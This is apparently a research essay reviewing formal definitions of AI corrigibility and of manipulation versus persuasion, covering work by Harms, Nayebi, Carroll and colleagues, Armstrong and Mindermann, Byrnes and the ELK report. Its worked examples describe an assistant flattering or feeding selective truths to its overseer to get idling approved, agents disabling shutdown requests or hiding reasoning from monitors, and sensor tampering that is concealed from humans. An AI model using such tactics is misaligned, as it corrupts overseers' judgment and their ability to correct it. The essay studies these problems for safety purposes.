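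About a year after publishing the formula, Harms found that it rewards an AI for making outcomes worse. Suppose half of all diners like pizza and half like broccoli. Each gives their favourite a value of 1, the other dish −1 and gravel −10. Under the formula, an obedient waiter gives diners a power of 1. A second waiter obeys orders that don't match the diner's real tastes and serves gravel when they do match. For this waiter, the formula's two terms cancel when v and v′ are the same. When they differ, the first term is 1 and the second is −10, a difference of 11. The two cases are equally likely, so the average is 5.5, and the second waiter scores higher than the obedient one. Real diners nearly always order what they like, so the second waiter would nearly always serve them gravel.

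Removing the second term would fix this error but create another. When the person's orders were ambiguous, the AI would have a reason to gather resources for whatever people typically want. Harms concluded that the formula was best kept as a cautionary tale. None of the other researchers who had read it seemed to notice the problem, so it is worth working through small examples before training anything on a formula like this.

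### Nayebi's five ranked objectives

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, avoids measuring the person's control directly and rewards the AI for specific behaviour that should preserve it. The setting is a game in which the AI can act at once, wait for a human to approve its action, or switch itself off. It can also send messages. The AI maximizes a weighted sum of five objectives, in this order of priority:

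1. Deference: +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a range of other objectives could be met, compared with doing nothing.
5. The ordinary task, with a limit B on how much it can be worth.

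The weights must be far enough apart that no gain on lower objectives can make up for a failure on a higher one. If the task is worth between −10 and 10, weights of 22 for truthfulness, 21 for low impact and 1 for the task are enough to deter lying. A lie loses 2 × 22 = 44 points and can gain at most 21 + 20 = 41 on the two lower objectives.

Each message is a statement in a formal language, and it counts as truthful if it correctly describes the state of the world and what the AI has observed. Silence earns the full point because it contains no false statement. Factual flattery also earns it, as does a selection of true statements that leaves the overseer with a false impression. The other objectives don't prevent this kind of manipulation. The penalty for switch access depends on whether the switch would work if someone pressed it, not on whether anyone still wants to press it. An assistant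 could therefore send accurate compliments, leave the switch alone, and wait for its lax overseer to approve its idling.

Nayebi proves that in a single round, every optimal policy puts waiting for approval, leaving the switch working, telling the truth and keeping its impact low ahead of the task, however rational the human is. Nayebi also proves that following these rules is neither necessary nor sufficient for an AI to be beneficial. To guarantee a benefit, Nayebi assumes vigilance and caution and applies Carey and Everitt's theorem. This assumes that the AI's messages have not impaired the overseer's judgment, which a definition of manipulation would need to establish.

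Further theorems cover AI systems that learn the objectives imperfectly. In a single round, the probability of a violation grows at most in proportion to the errors in the learned objectives and in planning, and wider gaps between the weights reduce that probability. Over many rounds, the stated condition for a net benefit is much harder to meet, because even the least useful safe round has to be worth at least B, the most that any round can be worth.

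### From definitions to tests and training

Carey and Everitt argue that a definition based on behaviour is easier to test than one based on intentions or incentives, because testers don't have to look inside the AI or assume that it maximizes anything. Their argument holds for some parts of these definitions.

| Definition | What tests of behaviour can show | What it needs to know about the person |
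|---|---|---|
| Shutdown instructability | Whether the AI obeys stop requests | Their true utility and what they know |
| Non-obstruction | Results with and without the AI, for the goals tested | How they would pursue each goal |
| Policy modification | Which corrections take effect | Every policy they could follow |
| Harms's power | Whether outcomes follow orders | How values lead to actions |
| Nayebi's objectives | Acting without approval and false statements | Nothing for the five objectives, but vigilance for the benefit |

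Even the parts that can be tested are hard to establish with the certainty the theorems require. If an AI obeys 300 stop requests in a row, its failure rate could still be about 1%. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary AI that someone has tampered with will ever break the rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

Nobody appears to have trained an AI on any of the five definitions in the table. Harms told Wilbin in an interview that effectively no one was working full time on making AI systems correctable, and that the field needed experiments. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) had already proposed some. The plan is to train language models, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, whose only goal is to keep a designated person able to guide and correct them. The training would use written examples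 and a formal measure as a reward. The plan includes tests for gradual manipulation, but the paper reports no results. It also cites Harms's formula as the measure, which now needs to be replaced.

Potham and Harms interpret control strictly. In one of their proposed training examples, a person asks for a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the AI refuses and offers accurate history instead. They label this a failure because the AI is pursuing something other than the person's power to correct it. By this standard, even honest persuasion is suspect when the AI has its own reasons for changing someone's mind.

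Experiments have tested a narrower goal, making an AI accept changes to its objective. *Corrigibility Transformation* first gives the agent a way to refuse updates without penalty, so it has no reason to spend effort preventing them. It then scores every action as if the agent had refused, and adds a small bonus for accepting. In a gridworld, an agent has to cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and it can take a detour to a button that disables such requests. With the transformed goal, the best action is to walk straight to the target and accept a shutdown if one is requested. Language models given the idea in a prompt, without training on it, were much less likely to disguise their reasoning from a monitor that could shut them down.

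The paper addresses Carey and Everitt's obedience condition and leaves vigilance and caution to whatever goal the designers started with. Its method also doesn't discourage the agent from preventing updates in ways that take no effort. A designer can make tampering with a button take a little effort, but for an assistant that works by writing messages, a flattering sentence may take no more effort than a neutral one.

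## Telling manipulation from legitimate persuasion

Several of the methods so far work only after someone has decided which influence is acceptable. Designers decide this when they choose a safe policy, declare part of a person's state delicate, or label examples for a detector. They can't decide it from the payoffs alone, since a clever lie about project 2 can have the same probabilities and rewards as the true report. To tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion, they have to use some other fact about the message, the system that sends it, or the person who reads it.

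Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and found that they rely on incentives, intent, covertness and harm. Under their own definition, which leaves out harm, a system manipulates if it "acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human" and does so intentionally and covertly.

The definition includes the words "as if" because of two awkward cases. A half-trained recommender may have an incentive to manipulate its users but not yet have found a way. An untrained recommender with random settings has no objective, and so no incentive, but by chance it might steer its users covertly and consistently. The definition counts the untrained system as manipulative and the half-trained one as harmless so far. Even a fixed table of responses qualifies as manipulative if it covertly influences everyone who interacts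 with it in many different settings.

Every behaviour fits some incentive, because one can always write an objective that gives 1 for whatever the system did and 0 for anything else. The paper therefore suggests considering only objectives that are much simpler to describe than the behaviour. Under this restriction, a lookup table that influences one person in one setting and otherwise responds at random does not count as manipulative, because an objective that picked out that setting would be as complicated as the table. However, a system that told one overseer one disastrous lie and otherwise behaved well would not count as manipulative either.

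### Intent

*The Reasons that Agents Act* makes "intentionally" precise. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car in the fire. He intends the payout, because he would have no reason to start the fire if the money were coming anyway. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

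Write π for the agent's policy, π̂ for an alternative and Y for a set of outcomes. The agent intends Y if, for some π̂,

E[ U under π ] ≤ E[ U under π̂, with Y fixed as π would have made it ],

and no smaller set of outcomes would do. The full definition also restricts Y to the circumstances in which the agent makes the difference. A recommender that earns reward for viewing time doesn't intend the viewing it gets from someone who has fallen asleep with the app on.

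In the running example, flattery is worth 9.5. If silence were guaranteed to leave the overseer in whatever setting flattery would have produced, silence would be worth 9.5 too, so the flatterer intends the lax setting. By the same reasoning, an assistant that can only send the true report or stay silent intends the overseer's change of mind. Intent distinguishes both assistants from one that wears people down as a side effect, but not from each other, because an honest adviser also intends to change someone's mind.

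The arson example also shows that this definition can exclude harm for which many people would hold the agent responsible, such as the damage to the car. A broader notion, indirect intent, includes side effects that the agent is almost certain to cause. Laws differ on how much intent matters. Carroll, Chan and colleagues note that market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in Britain.

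Outsiders can test the formal definition without knowing a system's goals, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. When a user described a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This suggests it gave the first answer to get the user to seek help.

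In another test that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. The paper offers two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognized what it was translating until the user named it, in which case the teaching was unintended. Or the explicit mention may have changed how it weighed helpfulness against harmlessness, in which case the teaching may have been intended. A developer would face the same ambiguity after telling an assistant "the overseer already approves" to see whether its flattery stopped.

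### Covertness

Influence is covert to the extent that people are unaware of the specific ways a system is trying to change them. The rationale is that people can consent to or resist only what they notice. On Carroll, Chan and colleagues' account, someone who knows about the influence and accepts it has been persuaded, while someone who knows about it and refuses but is influenced anyway has been coerced. A graphic picture of the effects of smoking therefore needn't be manipulative, even though it works on the emotions and tells smokers nothing new.

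Flattery is a problem for this criterion because it often works on people who notice it. An overseer can know that an assistant is flattering them, enjoy it and grade more generously. Conversely, a maths tutor that chooses the order of exercises may influence a student in ways the student doesn't notice, and few people would object. Carroll, Chan and colleagues accept that their definition includes some beneficial nudges.

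Covertness is also hard to measure. People may be wrong about how a system influences them, and asking them whether it did something can prompt them to say yes. The system's designers may not know how it influences people either. One could instead measure how well people understand the system, but by that measure a true report from a system nobody understands is as covert as flattery.

Ward and colleagues also define manipulation as intentional and covert influence, and they give appeals to a user's biases and emotions as examples of covert means. One reader objected that almost anything appeals to somebody's biases, so what counts as covert depends on the audience and on social norms. The objection seems right about these examples but less so about hidden influence in general, because whether an overseer knew that an assistant had chosen its words to raise its grade is a factual question,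 even if it is hard to answer.

### Harm

An action harms people, by a common definition, if they would have been better off without it. Harm in this sense is why people worry about manipulation, but it doesn't separate manipulation from legitimate persuasion. Tricking a patient into taking a life-saving medicine is manipulation, even though it does the patient good. Honest advice can also do harm, as when someone recommends an investment that then fails.

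What counts as harm is also a political question. A recommender may move its users to the left or the right, and people will disagree about which change is for the worse. Comparing users with how they would have developed without the recommender doesn't settle this, since they might have become more polarized anyway, and people can disagree about whether that baseline is acceptable.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues therefore leave harm out of their definition. They also consider a stricter rule that treats all intentional influence as manipulation. They think this rule is easier to justify where mistakes would have very serious consequences, but it would make the maths tutor, whose job is to change what students believe, useless.

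### Falsehood and selective truth

A simpler test is whether the message is true. It would catch the clever lie about project 2 and allow the true report, while most of the earlier definitions can't distinguish the two. But people can mislead each other with true statements. For example, if I don't want you to board a plane, I can tell you about recent crashes.

Suppose ten facts bear on the overseer's choice, six favouring project 1 and four favouring project 2. The overseer starts out undecided, and each fact doubles the odds in favour of one project. After hearing all ten, the overseer should give project 2 a 20% chance of being the better choice. If the assistant mentions only the four facts that favour project 2, and the overseer takes them for a fair sample, that figure is 94%, even though every sentence in the assistant's message is true.

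One could require instead that a message make the overseer's beliefs more accurate. This rules out the selective message but still allows some lies. If an overseer halves every cost estimate, an assistant that doubles the true figure leaves them with the right one. The requirement also allows some selective truths. If the overseer overrates both projects, the assistant can correct only the mistake about project 1. The overseer's beliefs are then more accurate, but the overseer chooses project 2 because they still overrate it.

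### The person's own judgment

Perhaps the person affected should decide. The difficulty is choosing when to ask, because the influence may change the answer.

Asking people afterwards whether they approve of how they were influenced fails in the case that matters most, because successful brainwashing leaves its victim glad of it. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper on changing reward functions gives a milder example. Alice tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it for fast food. If she changed her mind on her own, refusing overrides a decision that is hers to make. But if the assistant spent the meantime soothing her worries about her health, because a contented Alice gives better ratings, her new request is partly the assistant's doing. She may be truly satisfied in both cases, so asking her would not tell them apart.

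Asking people beforehand whether they approve of an influence protects them from brainwashing, but it can also leave their mistakes uncorrected. In another example from the paper, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot and at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. If only his initial judgment counts, the chatbot should encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them. The paper also adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. An assistant could motivate him, and he would approve of that now, but he would hate living as a poet.

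People also can't approve a specific argument before hearing it. An overseer can agree in advance to receive true and relevant reports, but that leaves open what counts as a fair report.

A more ambitious answer starts from what the person would conclude after unlimited reflection in good conditions. A message that moves them towards that conclusion is persuasion, and one that moves them away is manipulation. If the overseer would prefer project 2 on reflection, the true report passes and flattery fails. But a lie that makes project 2 look good also passes, because the test depends only on the overseer's conclusion.

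Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering but has several doubts about it. A person with unlimited time might go mad, and people might not converge on true beliefs. An AI that served the conclusions it predicted people would reach might also resist correction from those people today. The result could also depend on the order in which someone encounters the arguments. One could average over many possible paths, but choosing which paths should count is a value judgment.

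### What behaviour cannot reveal

Many of these tests require knowing what a person really wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an AI cannot learn this from observation alone, however long it watches people.

The paper models a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. If the person's policy is π, any pair with p(R) = π is a possible account of them. The paper assumes, in the AI's favour, that the AI already knows π exactly, including what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't add anything. Even then, every reward function is compatible with π, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always outputs π.

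Three extreme accounts fit any overseer equally well:

| What the overseer wants | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Exactly what they do | They always pick the best option |
| The opposite of what they do | They always pick the worst option |
| Nothing in particular | They follow fixed habits |

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest account doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an account. Given the policy, a program needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three accounts in the table, so they are among the simplest. A realistic account needs much more detail. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for goods, and the account would have to explain why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Reversing both halves of a realistic account gives another of nearly the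 same length, in which the person wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the extreme and reversed accounts for any reasonable programming language, but they argue only informally that realistic accounts are more complex.

An appendix applies this to manipulation. In the running example, the overseer approves of idling after being successfully flattered. They may still be rational and now want an easy-going assistant, or they may still want the work done but flattery has overridden their judgment. Both explanations predict the same behaviour, so even a complete record of what the overseer does cannot show that their preferences were overridden.

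The appendix's definition of overriding requires choosing a reward function first. An AI then overrides people's preferences when it puts them in a situation where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. If the overseer's real standards are those of setting 1, approving idling instead of project 1 loses them 5 points. Approving project 2 after the true report loses them 4, so the report overrides their preferences almost as much. If they always wanted the more useful project, the report doesn't override their preferences.

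This definition has no neutral point, because even an AI that leaves people as irrational as it found them counts as overriding their preferences. By this standard, it could often do better by taking decisions away from them. Uncertainty about the reward function doesn't make an AI cautious either. Suppose the assistant does project 1 in every case and is 99% sure that the lax setting is a corruption of the overseer's judgment, with a 1% chance that it reflects their real wishes. Successful flattery is then worth 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.05. Flattery fails one time in ten, so it averages 5.045, compared with 5 for silence, and the assistant flatters.

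People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree about who is being irrational. The theorem doesn't rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation, and that an AI would need such assumptions too.

Examining how a person reaches a decision might help distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. The paper describes a poker player who calls a bet. The player may want to win and call because the cards suggest a good chance of winning, or may want to please the opponent by losing and call because the opponent looks confident. The decision is the same, but the steps that lead to it differ. One could read those steps in a computer program if its variables meant what their names suggest, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

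### Objectives for people who change

Carroll and colleagues avoid the question of what a person really wants and compare ways of using all the standards the person might come to hold. They call their model, in which each cognitive state θ has its own reward function, a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An action a in state s leads to a new state and a new θ with probability

T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

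An objective scores the whole history of states, actions and cognitive states. The designers define what they mean by alignment by choosing that objective.

The paper calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob and his conspiracy theories are an example. Suppose the AI has three steps and doing nothing scores 0. As before, unconverted Bob rates each exposure at −100 and converted Bob rates it at +100.

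| Whose ratings count | Exposure at every step | Doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each step, starting unconverted | 100 | 0 |
| Initial Bob's, if he starts unconverted | −300 | 0 |
| Initial Bob's, if he starts converted | 300 | 0 |

The first objective rewards the AI for converting Bob. The second and third rows use the same objective, which is one way to interpret training on a reward model learned at the beginning. Like current-RF optimization, this objective protects Bob only if he starts out unconverted. Carroll and colleagues call the result in the third row reward lock-in, and the same thing happens to Charlie with his chatbot.

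A cautious designer might allow influence only when all of Bob's possible selves would approve. This rule leaves Bob alone whichever way he starts. But it also forbids helping another man with the same numbers, even if his new outlook would be an improvement. All eight objectives in the paper either reward unwanted influence or forbid too much, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable.

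Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no definitive notion of optimal behaviour when people's preferences change. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people help each other acceptably without one. The comparison covers eight objectives and doesn't prove that others would fail. But together with the result on behaviour, it suggests that a better formula won't help without better information about the person.

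### Byrnes's argument

In 2026, Byrnes argued that the search for a formula may be hopeless because the concept of manipulation is itself confused. On his account, people think of an action as their own if it began with their free will, which they imagine has no earlier cause. If someone lies to me about what a button does and I press it, the action seems to begin with the liar's will, with me as only the instrument. But human decisions do have earlier causes, including everything other people have said, so the intuitive distinction depends on a starting point that doesn't exist.

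Byrnes adds that whether people call influence "counsel" or "manipulation" depends partly on whether they approve of it. Books for ambitious people, for example, promise to teach influence rather than manipulation. An AI trained to avoid manipulation could learn the same habit. It might gradually shift people's norms towards its own goals and classify each step as helpful advice.

Byrnes doubts that an AI could get by with this confused idea for long, even though people do. An engineer out walking can see the moon as following her, yet calculate lunar trajectories correctly at work by using a different model. Similarly, an AI that becomes good at predicting people will plan with an accurate model of what causes their decisions. If the idea of manipulation exists only in the less accurate model, it won't constrain those plans.

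Byrnes also considers an AI with no stake in what people end up wanting, which is roughly what path-specific objectives and indifference aim for. He finds this closer to the ordinary idea of respecting someone, but rejects it because he most wants advanced AI to discover important truths and explain them. To explain something new and unintuitive, a teacher has to notice where the listener is confused and try another approach. This means optimizing the listener's beliefs, and a change in beliefs can change desires.

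Byrnes presents the conclusion as his current guess, not a proof. His practical objection to indifference seems stronger than the argument from free will, because a concept that comes from a muddled intuition can still have a useful, precise counterpart, as many concepts in physics do. But any such counterpart would have to allow for teaching, and the indifferent designs don't.

### Replies

Some readers replied that deception can be described without assuming uncaused free will. In their description, a deceiver uses lies or half-truths to predictably give false beliefs to someone who has preferences, and that person then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the deceiver. This works for many ordinary cases but is less helpful for an AI that changes the preferences themselves.

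Harms defended his comparison with a null policy by distinguishing terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, from the plans that serve them. An AI that tells someone the shop is closed changes their plan to go there, but not what they value. The penalty should apply only to changes in terminal values.

This greatly improves the result in the running example. Suppose the overseer always wanted the more useful project, so that the true report changes only a plan, while flattery changes what the overseer values. The report then keeps its full 7.4 points, and flattery scores 9.5 − 0.9λ, where λ is the weight of the penalty. The report scores higher once λ exceeds about 2.3, which it could never do under the original penalty. But the clever lie also changes only a plan, so it keeps its 7.4 points too, and a separate rule is needed to deal with it. The AI also has to know which of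 the overseer's attitudes are values and which are plans, and according to Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem it can't learn this from behaviour alone. Harms himself worries about an AI that warps people's values by telling them a series of facts.

Another proposal would let an AI optimize people's beliefs only in permitted ways, often with a short horizon. For example, designers could reward an assistant when the overseer correctly answers questions about both projects, but not for the choice the overseer then makes. This would give the assistant a reason to teach and to notice confusion, as Byrnes wants. The message with only four of the ten facts would score badly if the questions covered the other six. But someone has to write the questions and know the answers, which is hardest for the new discoveries that Byrnes has in mind. The method also protects the overseer only if the answers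 are right, since a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory wants people to understand too.

The least ambitious reply is to let people judge individual cases instead of using a formula. This may not lead to the best possible future, but it could lead to one that people like a great deal, by both their present and later standards. It is probably the most practical option for current chatbots, and it resembles what developers already do with raters and written principles. Byrnes objects that an AI could gradually shift the judgment this approach relies on. Developers could reduce this risk by using judges who haven't talked to the AI, although those judges would still have to read what it wrote.

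Judges also need to know what the AI knows, or they can't tell that a message left out six facts or that a reassuring account is false. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, studies how to train an AI to reveal this. In its main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault with cameras that can be fooled. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and fools the cameras. If the AI answers questions by translating what it knows into human terms, it says that the diamond is gone. If it answers by predicting what a person watching the video would conclude, it says that the diamond is safe. Both methods give the same answers in cases that people can judge correctly, so training on those cases may produce either.

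The report discusses subtle manipulation in an appendix, but its main aim is limited to getting good answers in cases as straightforward as tampering with a sensor. Such answers would expose the clever lie about project 2 and could help a judge learn what a selective message omitted. The judge would still have to decide whether the omission was unfair.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl et al., 2026) proves that even the narrower aim of producing an honest agent cannot be guaranteed by training on feedback that depends only on the agent's behaviour, even when all the feedback is perfect. The agent may instead learn to give answers that people would rate as true. Such training may still often work, since the theorem rules out only a guarantee. The theorem also does not rule out methods that use more than behaviour, such as examining a model's internal activity.
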